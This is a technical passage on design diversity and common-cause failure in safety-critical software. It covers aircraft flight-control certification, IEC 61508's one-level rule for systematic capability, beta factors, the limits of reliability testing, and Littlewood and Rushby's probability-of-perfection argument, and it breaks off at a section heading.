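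An aircraft might have a main flight control program with many automatic protections and a backup that only passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. If the backup has simpler behaviour and uses fewer sensors, there is a good case that the two are functionally independent. Writing the same requirement once as text and once as a diagram would not make them so, according to the ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team. The team admits it is difficult to set clear criteria for how different two functions must be.

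If two teams write the backup program in different languages, they may achieve item development independence, but both versions will still contain any mistake in the backup's requirements. Using two compilers on one program protects against even less, because it may catch an error in a compiler but not one in the source code. The certifiers' team therefore prefers protection at a high level of the design, where it tends to cover more kinds of mistake, and wants designers to choose each difference to address a particular weakness.

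Neither kind amounts to failure independence, because different mistakes can still make two programs fail on the same input.

### What a common mode analysis has to examine

Manufacturers have to check their claims of independence in a common mode analysis. ARP4761A, a safety assessment standard published in December 2023, describes the industry method. Engineers list every independence assumption behind their conclusions about hazardous and catastrophic conditions. They then write a questionnaire for the project covering everything that might defeat those assumptions, including errors in specification, design, manufacturing, installation and maintenance. For each assumption, they record what could go wrong and what would prevent or limit the harm.

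The ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team considers this method's treatment of development errors insufficient and recommends assessing them separately in more detail. The assessment should cover every catastrophic condition, whether caused by a loss of function or a wrong output, and include systems that supply power, hydraulic pressure or data if an error in them could contribute. Engineers can use fault trees to show which combinations of errors cause a catastrophe, but they must not assign probabilities to development errors.

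An analysis can miss mistakes if it is too coarse or too detailed. If the analyst treats a whole flight control computer as one block, the analysis may miss that a single mistake can disable both the normal controls and the function that switches to a backup. Each filter and limit may look simple and correct when the analyst examines it separately, even though the mistake lies in how they work together.

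The team illustrates the method with an imaginary flap control system that has two lanes, each with its own processor and software. The command lane controls the motor and the monitor lane enables it, and both lanes have to release the brakes. It would be catastrophic if the flaps stopped working and the crew got no warning.

In one case, a software mistake in the command lane keeps the brakes on, and another in the monitor lane stops that lane from reporting the fault. The example treats the protection against a mistake shared by both programs as adequate because the programs have different functions, separate development processes and different processors. Analysts would still have to examine the system specification separately.

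In the example, the monitor lane's processor helps release the brakes and also checks for flaps that do not respond. A mistake in the processor's design could stop both functions, so the flaps would fail silently. Even if the two functions have separate requirements, sharing a processor means they are not independent, and the designers have to change the system.

Identical parts can be acceptable if the system contains the effect of a design mistake they share. In the example, both lanes use the same type of input and output chip, and a design mistake in it could corrupt the flap position that both lanes send to the main flight controls. This is acceptable because the data carry a check code, so the flight control system would detect the corruption and use a safe default value.

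The team says its example illustrates the method and does not set policy on which designs are acceptable. The team also has no estimate of how likely the two software mistakes in the accepted case are to show up on the same flight. The analysis gives certifiers good reason to think the developers would not make the same mistake twice, but much less reason to think two different mistakes would not show up together.

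### How much exposure certifiers tolerate

Full protection is not always practical, particularly for electronic flight controls. The ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team compares the problem to fragments from a burst engine. Designers try to separate vital systems so that one fragment cannot destroy them all, but on some aircraft a fragment from one engine might still hit another. Designers must take every practical precaution and justify the remaining exposure.

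The same applies to software mistakes. If no further protection is feasible, a manufacturer might point to a data link's very long service history, or show by complete testing and analysis that a component is simple. More testing of a complex system can also help. The team puts little trust in crew action, because pilots can't train for unforeseen failures and some flight control failures leave them too little time to act. Certifiers treat all these as reasons to accept the remaining exposure, but don't count them as protection against it.

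Manufacturers and authorities have often argued about whether careful development could be enough without an error-tolerant design. The team holds that both are necessary. This conflicts slightly with ARP4754A, which lets a manufacturer develop two independent programs less rigorously than it would a single program. The conflict is small in practice because a pair at level B still has to meet the second most demanding set of objectives.

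The four authorities agreed on the method and the documents they expect, but not on a test for whether the result is acceptable, because they thought full agreement would require overly prescriptive rules. A manufacturer therefore has to discuss the design with its authority early, and another authority may still judge the remaining exposure differently.

### Four programs on the Airbus A320

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 as the first civil aircraft with digital electrical flight controls. Ashmore and colleagues describe its two types of flight control computer, which come from different manufacturers and use different processors. One type controls the elevators and ailerons, and the other controls the spoilers and elevators. Each computer has a command lane and a monitor lane with different software, which makes four programs in all.

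The computer compares the outputs of its two lanes. If they differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system isolates that computer and another takes over. The comparison can't detect a mistake that makes both lanes produce the same wrong output. Using different software in each lane makes this less likely. If a mistake shuts down every computer of the first type, one working computer of the second type is enough to control the aircraft.

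Airbus built all four programs to the most stringent civil standard of the time. It treated their dissimilarity as an extra precaution and did not use it to justify less rigorous development. The aircraft also has a mechanical backup for the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, but Airbus did not rely on it to meet the safety objectives for the electrical system.

By December 1992, the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours. On one occasion an aircraft lost both of its elevator and aileron computers because the air conditioning failed and a batch of computers contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range. The other type of computer took over. This is good evidence for using different hardware, but it shows little about whether the four programs would have avoided a common software failure.

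### Why Boeing gave up separate source code

The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three lanes. The lanes use processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, so they also need different compilers for the programming language Ada. Each computer monitors its lanes against one another, and the system takes the middle of the three computers' outputs, so a wildly wrong output from one computer has no effect if the other two are right.

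Boeing had already tried separate development on the 7J7, an earlier project that led to the 777's flight control system. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that, in Boeing's view, they permanently lost their independence. This problem is hard to avoid, because the engineers who wrote the requirements spread one interpretation to every team if they answer the questions, and if they refuse, the teams have to guess and some will guess wrong.

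Boeing dropped its plan for separately written source code on the 777, but accounts differ on what it did instead. Most describe one Ada program compiled for three processors, while Ashmore and colleagues say that different teams developed the software in each lane. They too conclude that most of the dissimilarity comes from the hardware and compilers. If the lanes do share source code, a mistake in it is present in all nine, and choosing the middle value cannot remove it.

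The computers were required to have at most a 1 in 10 billion probability per flight hour of a failure that could prevent safe flight and landing. Engineers can calculate the probability of hardware breakdowns and compare it with that target, but the certifiers' methods don't give a probability for mistakes in the source code.

Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the two aircraft that manufacturers cannot rely on design diversity to protect against common software failures. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because neither company made a specific claim about how much protection its dissimilar software gave, so the two cases cannot show that it gave none. Boeing's experience is better evidence that development independence is hard to maintain in a large project, even when the company intends to keep its teams apart.

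### When two development tools share a library

Manufacturers can also use dissimilar tools to check the software they are building. Many use a code generator, which turns a design model into source code. If nobody verifies that code, a mistake in the tool could reach the aircraft. The manufacturer therefore has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be trusted for that use. For level A software, this requires the most demanding of five qualification levels.

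A cheaper method might be to run two code generators on the same model and compare the results. DO-330, the standard for qualifying tools, mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative method but does not define how much credit they earn. An aviation software forum found this question so controversial that it withdrew the proposed paper. Pothon then published his own view, which is not official policy.

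In one of his examples, the first generator produces the code for the aircraft, the second produces another version, and a checker compares the two. He argues that the first generator then needs no qualification. The second generator and the checker need only the lowest qualification level, as long as the manufacturer uses them just to verify the source code. The manufacturer still has to check other properties, such as running time and memory use, and cannot reduce the testing of the finished program.

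This works only if the two generators do not make the same mistake. Suppose two companies write them separately, but both use the same mathematics library, which rounds a constant incorrectly. Both versions of the code will contain the wrong constant, and the checker will report a match. Pothon therefore rules out shared code components such as libraries. He adds that two tools written in the same programming language might not count as dissimilar, because their shared compiler or interpreter could put the same error into both.

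He also doesn't think manufacturers can simply apply the level assignment rules to tools, for example by replacing one tool at the highest qualification level with two at the next level down. Two dissimilar flight programs are both on the aircraft, so one can take over from the other, but when two code generators are used, only one version of the code flies. A generator that crashes is harmless because it produces no software, but if a mistake gets past the checker, there is no second version to stop it in flight.

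The ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team has a similar concern about airborne software. It treats the command and monitor programs in the flap example as independent items, but notes that analysts should also consider mistakes from shared development tools, libraries and models.

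## Why does IEC 61508 allow a gain of only one level?

Aircraft certifiers start from the consequences of a mistake and decide how rigorously a manufacturer must develop each program. Assessors who work to IEC 61508 often start with finished parts from several suppliers and decide what rating the assembled system deserves. If two parts are different enough, the assessor may rate the pair one level above the weaker part. Adding a third or fourth part does not raise the rating further.

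### What systematic capability measures

Reeve (2014) explains in *Systematic Capability for Elements* that engineers can calculate how likely hardware is to break down, but not how likely systematic failures are, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. IEC 61508 instead grades the precautions people took against these failures.

This grade, called systematic capability, runs from SC 1 to SC 4. It measures confidence that an element, such as a sensor or valve, is well enough protected against systematic failures for the safety integrity level (SIL) with the same number. In Reeve's example, a temperature transmitter rated SC 2 meets the systematic requirements of SIL 2. The rating covers only the function the manufacturer specified, and it applies only if the user installs and maintains the transmitter according to its safety manual.

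A supplier usually earns the rating by following a prescribed development process. The standard's tables set out which techniques to use and how thoroughly to apply them. For example, they make no recommendation about static, dynamic and failure analysis at SIL 1, but recommend it from SIL 2 upwards and expect more thorough work at each higher level. A supplier can also rely on a record of successful use, and existing software has a separate route.

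An SC rating, like an aviation development assurance level, does not specify a failure probability that an assessor could multiply, so any rule for combining two ratings has to be a convention.

### Combining two SC 2 elements

Kenexis, a consultancy that also sells software for managing safety systems, quotes the rule from clause 7.4.3 of Part 2 of the standard. The rule applies when a systematic fault in one element can make the safety function fail only if another element also has a systematic fault. If both elements are rated SC N and are sufficiently independent, the assessor may treat the combination as SC N+1.

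Suppose a chemical plant needs a SIL 3 shutdown on high pressure, but the designer can buy only pressure transmitters rated SC 2. One transmitter is not enough, and two identical ones are still SC 2 because they contain the same design faults. Two transmitters with different designs, either of which can trigger the shutdown, can count as SC 3 if the designer justifies their independence. The computer and the valve must also reach SC 3.

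Reeve says the assessor must start from the lowest rating if the ratings differ. The table shows the result for various combinations of sufficiently independent elements.

| Elements | Rating of the combination | Gain over the best element |
|---|---|---|
| SC 1 and SC 2 | SC 2 | none |
| SC 2 and SC 2 | SC 3 | one level |
| Three at SC 2 | SC 3 | one level |
| Four at SC 2 | SC 3 | one level |
| SC 3 and SC 3 | SC 4 | one level |

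Microchip, a chip manufacturer, notes that the rule may be applied to an SC N element only once. Four SC 2 elements can therefore reach only SC 3. Without this limit, a designer could combine them into two SC 3 pairs, then combine those pairs to reach SC 4.

This restriction is justified because diverse channels can still share mistakes. Suppose each of the four channels fails on 1 demand in 200, which is within the SIL 2 range. One in twenty of those failures comes from a mistake in the specification that all four share, and the rest are independent. The shared mistake then defeats every channel on 1 demand in 4,000. Two channels fail together on about 1 demand in 3,700, which is good enough for SIL 3. SIL 4 requires 1 in 10,000 or better, but four channels still fail together on about 1 demand in 4,000, because the second channel has already removed nearly all the failures that diversity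 can remove.

This explains why later channels should get less credit, but not why the first extra channel should get exactly one level. Each level covers a factor of ten, so a gain of one level is close to the tenfold improvement that Britain's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations suggested for software diversity. If the two channels in the example failed independently, they would fail together on 1 demand in 40,000, which is two levels better than either alone, but the rule gives credit for only one. Like the British limit of 1 in 10,000, one level is a round number of a sensible size.

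### Redundant hardware can gain more

The standard allows a larger gain for random hardware failures. The maximum SIL a designer may claim for a subsystem rises with the number of failed channels it can tolerate. *Concepts and Requirements*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the limits for a smart sensor when 85% of its failures are either safe or detected by its own diagnostics. A single sensor can support up to SIL 1, an arrangement that tolerates one failed sensor up to SIL 2, and one that tolerates two up to SIL 3.

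Reeve gives the example of a subsystem with three redundant elements. The best of them supports SIL 2 on hardware grounds, and because the subsystem can tolerate two failures, the subsystem's hardware rating rises two levels to SIL 4. The lowest systematic capability among the three is SC 2, which rises one level to SC 3. The lower of the two results applies, so the subsystem is suitable for SIL 3. The designer still has to calculate the probability of hardware failure and show that the complete safety function meets its target.

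This difference makes sense because a third channel protects against worn-out parts almost as much as the second did, but doesn't protect against a mistake in a specification that all the channels share.

### What "sufficient independence" requires

To gain the extra level, the designer has to carry out a common-cause failure analysis. It must show that interference between the elements, or between the elements and their environment, is unlikely enough for the SIL of the safety function. The same two transmitters might therefore be independent enough for SIL 2 but not for SIL 3. According to Kenexis, the standard suggests four ways to achieve this:

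- functional diversity, which means using different approaches to achieve the same result
- diverse technologies, which means using different types of equipment
- avoiding common parts and services, such as a power supply, whose failure could make all the channels fail dangerously
- avoiding common procedures for operation, maintenance and testing.

The last of these is easy to overlook. If a technician calibrates two transmitters of completely different designs with the same faulty gauge, both will give wrong pressure readings.

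The list comes from a note about hardware, and two programs could do well on all four points but still contain the same misunderstanding of the plant. The word "interference" is also a poor description of how diverse programs fail together. It fits a program that floods a shared network and blocks the other's messages, but not two programs that both mishandle a slow loss of pressure. A designer could therefore show that interference is very unlikely without examining whether the same demands are hard for both programs.

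### The beta factor

In the four-channel example, one failure in twenty affected every channel. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor, and here it is 5%. If each of two channels has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of $p$, the usual approximation for the pair is

$$\text{pfd}_{AB} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

The first term covers failures with a shared cause. The second covers coincidences between failures that have nothing to do with each other. Dividing $p$ by this joint pfd gives the improvement from the second channel:

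$$\frac{p}{\text{pfd}_{AB}} \approx \frac{1}{\beta + (1-\beta)^2\,p}.$$

As the channels get better, $p$ approaches zero and the improvement approaches $1/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5%, a second channel can improve reliability at most twentyfold.

| pfd of each channel | Joint pfd with a beta of 5% | Improvement | Improvement if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 71 | 7 times | 10 times |
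| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,700 | 17 times | 100 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19,600 | just under 20 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | about 20 times | 10,000 times |

Beta has little effect on the result when the channels are unreliable, but determines almost all of it when they are reliable. A beta of 1% would allow up to a hundredfold improvement, and a beta of 10% up to tenfold. The one-level rule therefore limits the gain about as much as a beta of 10% would.

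### Why a beta for software is disputed

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) gives guidance in Part 6 on quantifying these effects, but describes the method as one for hardware-related effects. The method suits hardware because a plant may have hundreds of similar relays, and maintenance records can show what fraction of failures involved two relays failing together from heat or damp. That fraction will probably be similar for the next relays of that type in the same kind of cabinet.

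A pair of programs has no such history. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the fraction was about 2% for an average pair but ranged from zero to 100% across individual pairs, so choosing 5% for a new pair would be a guess. The analyst would also need a pfd for each program, but IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, states that systematic safety integrity usually cannot be quantified.

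An analyst who keeps beta fixed can also give credit for a reduction in joint failures that never happened. Suppose the developers of the channels that fail on 1 demand in 200 remove most of the faults that affect only one channel. Each channel now fails on 1 demand in 2,000, but the shared mistake in the specification still makes both fail on 1 in 4,000, so the true beta has risen from 5% to 50%. An analyst who still uses 5% will calculate a joint pfd of about 1 in 40,000, which is ten times too low.

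The argument for using a beta anyway is that analysts who calculate the risk of a whole plant need some figure, because leaving out shared software failures amounts to assuming that they never happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's starting assumption is the opposite extreme and amounts to a beta of 100%. Analysts can try several betas, such as 1%, 10% and 100%, to find out how much the plant's risk depends on the assumption. A beta is much less useful as evidence that a particular pair of programs meets its target.

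### How the car industry splits a requirement

ISO 26262, the automotive standard, has a similar rule called ASIL decomposition. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the most demanding. Below them is QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary good practice is enough. The designer starts from a requirement at one level and divides it between independent elements at lower levels. Microchip lists the permitted combinations:

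| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, or B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the numbers in each pair add up to the original level. Two ASIL B elements can therefore meet an ASIL D requirement, a gain of two levels, while two SC 2 elements gain only one. The two methods give different credit in this case, although Microchip calls them essentially equivalent. The comparison is only rough because an automotive level and an IEC 61508 level don't represent the same step in risk. Aviation's rules also let two programs at level B replace one at level A.

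Microchip justifies such combinations partly by saying that engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of independent channels. It also states, as a modelling assumption, that there are no common causes of failure. These assumptions may be convenient for calculating random hardware failures, but they give no reason to expect two programs to fail independently.

### Does one extra channel earn credit twice?

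Ricque (2013), an engineer at the French company Sagem, criticised a version of the one-level rule that he found in IEC 61511. He wrote in *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that a SIL 3 function normally needs two channels to tolerate a hardware failure. Designers would usually have chosen two SC 3 devices, but the rule allows them to use two SC 2 devices instead, because together they count as SC 3. He asked why anybody would still buy SC 3 equipment, and suggested requiring an additional channel or making diversity compulsory.

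In *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, Squair (2013) replied that the rule makes sense only if the second systematic fault is independent of the first. IEC 61508 does require sufficient independence, so two identical devices would not normally qualify. This partly answers the objection, but the second channel still earns credit twice. Suppose one of two different SC 2 transmitters has failed and nobody has noticed. The hardware rating relies on the other working alone, but a systematic fault in that transmitter is now enough to prevent the shutdown. Until the failed transmitter is repaired, the plant has only SC 2 protection for a SIL 3 function.

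The process industries seem to have dropped the clause. Kenexis says the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 defines systematic capability but sets no requirement that uses it. The consultancy prefers this, as it doubts that diverse devices make systematic failures unlikely. It also warns that a supplier's rating does not cover mistakes the user makes when building the device into a system.

### What counts as an element?

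Ricque also objected that fault tolerance belongs to a group of devices performing a particular function, so it depends on where the designer draws the boundary. He compared this with the unstable definition of a subsystem, and asked what happens if two out of three devices must agree before the system acts. Two systematic faults can defeat either that arrangement or a one-out-of-two system, so both appear to earn one level. But if each device fails independently on 1 demand in 100, a one-out-of-two system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and a two-out-of-three system on about 3 in 10,000. A one-out-of-three system would fail on only 1 in a million, yet it also earns one level.

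Where the boundary of an element is drawn also matters for software. An analyst who compares only two application programs may find that they share nothing, even if their computers run the same operating system. The designer should therefore include in each element everything its channel needs to work, however the drawings define it.

Packaging could also hide a second use of the rule. Suppose a manufacturer puts two different SC 2 processors in one box and has the box rated SC 3. Another company combines that box with a different SC 3 box, built the same way, and claims SC 4. The SC 4 claim then rests on four SC 2 processors, which the rule forbids, but the second company may have seen only the SC 3 ratings on the two data sheets. An assessor therefore needs to know how each supplier obtained its rating.

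### The third edition

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC circulated a committee draft of the new edition in October 2022. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, warned that some of the changes would make people very unhappy. National committees voted on a later draft of Part 2 between February and May 2025, and IEC (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on the final text of that part.

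The draft of the new edition that IEC (2025) circulated still has a clause 7.4.3 on combining elements to achieve the required systematic capability, so some rule of this kind will probably remain. It adds a compulsory annex on analysing common-cause failures, including what starts them and how they spread, which could make claims of sufficient independence more consistent. It also clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability an element has achieved.

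For software, IEC (2026) lists new requirements for development tools and extends the rules for existing software to SC 3 and SC 4. While designing the architecture, developers will also have to analyse how the software could fail, instead of leaving this to the later safety assessment. If they find a weakness common to both channels while designing, they can still change the design.

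## What evidence could justify more credit?

An assessor who knew how often two particular programs fail together would not need a claim limit or a one-level rule. The most direct way to find out is to test the pair as a single system on realistic demands and count the joint failures. This works for modest claims, and researchers have looked for arguments that could support stronger ones with less testing.

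### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability $p$, and testers draw demands at random in the mix the plant produces. The chance that the system passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which for small $p$ is almost exactly $e^{-np}$. An assessor who wants confidence $1-\alpha$ needs enough tests that a system as bad as $p$ would pass them all with probability no higher than $\alpha$:

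$$e^{-np} \le \alpha, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}.$$

British inspectors expect 46,000 failure-free tests for a claim of 1 in 10,000. This number corresponds to 99% confidence, where $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\ln 100$ is about 4.605. The times in this table are based on five minutes per test, as for Sizewell B's primary system.

| Claimed pfd | Tests for 50% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Time for the 99% tests |
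|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 4,605 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 46,052 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 460,517 | over 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 46 million | 438 years |

Raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes about 50% more tests, while showing that the failure probability is ten times lower takes ten times as many. The last row is the target for Sizewell B's two systems together. A thousand test rigs could finish the tests for that target in about five months, but the simulator would have to reproduce accurately even conditions that account for 1 demand in 10 million.

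If the system fails once and nobody changes it, the assessor needs about 66,000 tests instead of 46,000 to support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. In practice the developers would correct the fault, and a correction can introduce a new one. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) says the only way to rule that out is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure, so the test count more or less starts again.

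Littlewood and Rushby consider this kind of testing feasible down to about 1 in 10,000. Some aviation engineers distrust it altogether. In a survey of industry practice for ONR, one said that the formula gives exaggerated confidence because it treats each run of a program like a coin toss. A trip system fits the formula better than a flight control program does, because its demands are rare and separate. But it runs for months between demands, and a test that begins with a restart will not reveal a fault that depends on how long the system has been running.

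Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this measurement, and a developer who does only what a standard requires may miss a chance to reduce risk.

### Targets that no test programme can reach

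In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft system with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. That target means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

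Developers can also try to extrapolate with a reliability growth model, which projects how much less often a program will fail as they remove more faults. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to published data on six programs. For one of them, it predicted that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to be removed first, leaving those that rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

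Systems that act less often are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 months. A reactor trip system also receives few demands, but each realistic test takes minutes.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion, 1,000 hours without a failure give even odds of another 1,000. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours of testing. Anyone who claims higher reliability than this after a short test must have started with a strong belief in the program.

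A developer's record is one possible source of such a belief. Suppose a development method has produced $n$ systems and all of them met their reliability target. Starting from no opinion about the method, the probability that the next system will also meet it is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten successes, this probability is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new system falls short. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a good test result gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

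### Why assuming independence only moves the problem

If programs fail independently, diversity could offer a way around these limits, because each program would need only a modest failure rate. Butler and Finelli consider three versions with majority voting, each of which fails on one input in a million. With independent failures and one input per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. That figure comes almost entirely from the independence assumption, without which the system's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

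For two channels, write $D$ for the difference between the true joint pfd and the product of the separate pfds:

$$\text{pfd}_{AB} = \text{pfd}_A \times \text{pfd}_B + D.$$

$D$ counts in full toward the joint pfd, so to claim a joint pfd of 1 in 10 million, the assessor must show that $D$ is also no bigger than 1 in 10 million. Measuring $D$ directly takes about as many tests as measuring the joint pfd.

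Testers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a long test without joint failures. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for a century would most likely see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would claim a joint failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

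Butler and Finelli add that experiments can disprove independence but cannot confirm it for very reliable programs. Knight and Leveson could reject it because their programs failed together often enough for the joint failures to be counted. Two very reliable programs would produce no joint failures in any practical experiment, whether or not they were independent. Evidence from earlier projects has the same weakness as a developer's record, because finding little dependence in several pairs of programs does not make it nearly certain that the next pair will be similar.

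Butler and Finelli left open the possibility that someone might find a formula in which the joint failure terms disappear or become negligible, and which needs only quantities that moderate testing can establish.

### A channel that may never fail

Littlewood and Rushby's argument has roughly that form, although one of its quantities is hard to establish by testing. They developed it in full in the 2012 version of their paper, for a pair with a complex channel A and a very simple channel B. The assessor accepts that A contains faults and estimates its pfd. B may be simple enough to have no design faults, in which case Littlewood and Rushby call it perfect. A perfect channel does what safety requires on every demand. Matching a written specification is not enough, because the specification may be wrong.

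Let $q$ be the probability that B is imperfect. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails on every demand that A fails on. But whether B contains a fault is a fact about the whole program, and it does not depend on which demand comes next. If the assessor knows $\text{pfd}_A$ and $q$, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

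$$\text{pfd}_{AB} \le \text{pfd}_A \times q.$$

The difficulty model leads to the same result. A program can fail on demand $x$ only if it is imperfect, so B's difficulty $\theta_B(x)$ can never exceed $q$. Averaging over the programs that B's developers might have produced gives

$$\sum_x p(x)\, f_A(x)\, \theta_B(x) \;\le\; q \sum_x p(x)\, f_A(x) = q \times \text{pfd}_A.$$

The multiplication worked for Sizewell B's simple hardware because the backup's chance of failing was about the same on every demand. Here the chance only has to stay at or below $q$ on every demand, so the assessor does not need to know which demands A is more likely to fail on.

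Suppose A has a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The bound on the pair's pfd is then $10^{-4} \times 10^{-2}$, or 1 in a million. Supporting that figure directly at 99% confidence would take 4.6 million tests of the pair, compared with 46,000 tests to support A's pfd. The bound averages over two cases. With 99% probability, B has no design fault and the pair never fails because of one, but there is a 1% chance that the pair is no better than A.

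### Justifying the probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of $q$ between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such a probability. The evidence would include a precise mathematical statement of what safety requires, a machine-checked proof that the program satisfies it, and tests that produce no failures. The assessor would also have to consider anything the proof leaves out, such as the sensors. If the final assessment finds a single fault, the channel can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole channel must be replaced.

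A $q$ of 1 in 100 can mean that about one in a hundred channels developed to the same standard for similar problems would contain a fault. By the formula for a developer's record, somebody who started with no opinion would need to see 98 perfect channels before giving the next one a 99% chance of being perfect. Confirming that any past channel was perfect is also hard, since one that has run for years without failing may still have a fault. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* covers how to use the operating experience of earlier, similar systems as evidence about a new one.

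Testing B can help if its possible faults are not too rare. Suppose the assessor first gives B a 10% chance of being imperfect, and thinks any fault would affect at least 1 demand in 1,000. After 4,600 tests without a failure, the chance of imperfection falls to about 1 in 900. If a fault might affect only 1 demand in a million, the same tests would leave the 10% almost unchanged. A fault that rare would do little harm, so requiring perfection seems too strict. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop a version of the argument for a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

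Views on software perfection have become more hopeful. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no problem yet qualified. Littlewood and Rushby think the best explanation for the good record of the most carefully developed aircraft software is that much of it has no critical faults.

The safety record of certified jets is strong evidence that their code meets its requirements, but weaker evidence that those requirements are safe. According to the aviation engineers who contributed to the research for ONR, since 1992 no certified jet in service has been lost because its software failed to meet its requirements. Several accidents, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, happened because the software met unsafe requirements. Perfection in Littlewood and Rushby's sense requires both the code and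 the requirements to be right, so a proof about the code covers only part of the claim. I expect the best candidates for such a claim to be devices that do one simple thing, such as tripping the reactor when a pressure reading passes a limit.

### Mistakes that affect both channels

A simple second channel does not help if the engineers have misunderstood what safety requires, or if both channels rely on the same faulty sensor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$, the assessor's probability that some such shared problem exists:

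$$\text{pfd}_{AB} \le C + \text{pfd}_A \times q.$$

They make the very pessimistic assumption that a shared problem would cause the pair to fail on every demand. They also suggest a cautious value for $C$ of 1 in 100,000, taken from British limits on claims about common-cause failures. This value must also cover some dependence between the assessor's beliefs about A and B. For example, an assessor who sees A fail a test may suspect that the requirements are wrong and so lose confidence in B too.

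| pfd of A | Chance that B is imperfect | Product | Bound including shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 99,900 |

From the second row down, better evidence about B makes hardly any difference. To claim Sizewell B's figure of 1 in 10 million, an assessor would need $C$ to be below that. Littlewood and Rushby think 1 in 10 million might be plausible for genuine shared faults, but they prefer the larger figure because it leaves room for the other doubts.

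An incident in February 2005 illustrates what $C$ has to cover. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the system gave control to the healthier one. That computer calculated the right pump commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy, which affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer. Proving that each program met its requirements would not have revealed the mistake.

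### Adding up the doubts

An assessor who works with confidence levels can avoid some assumptions about how the two beliefs are related. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) uses this approach, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's chance of being imperfect is also below 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 15% (5% plus 10%), however closely the doubts are connected. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the joint pfd is below 1 in 100 million.

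The remaining 15% is a serious limitation, because the rule puts no limit on the joint pfd if either claim is wrong. To reach 99% confidence, the assessor might allow half a per cent of doubt about each channel. That would require about 53,000 tests of A instead of 46,000, and 99.5% confidence in a probability for B that nobody has experience of assessing.

### Believing that a pair is no worse than independent

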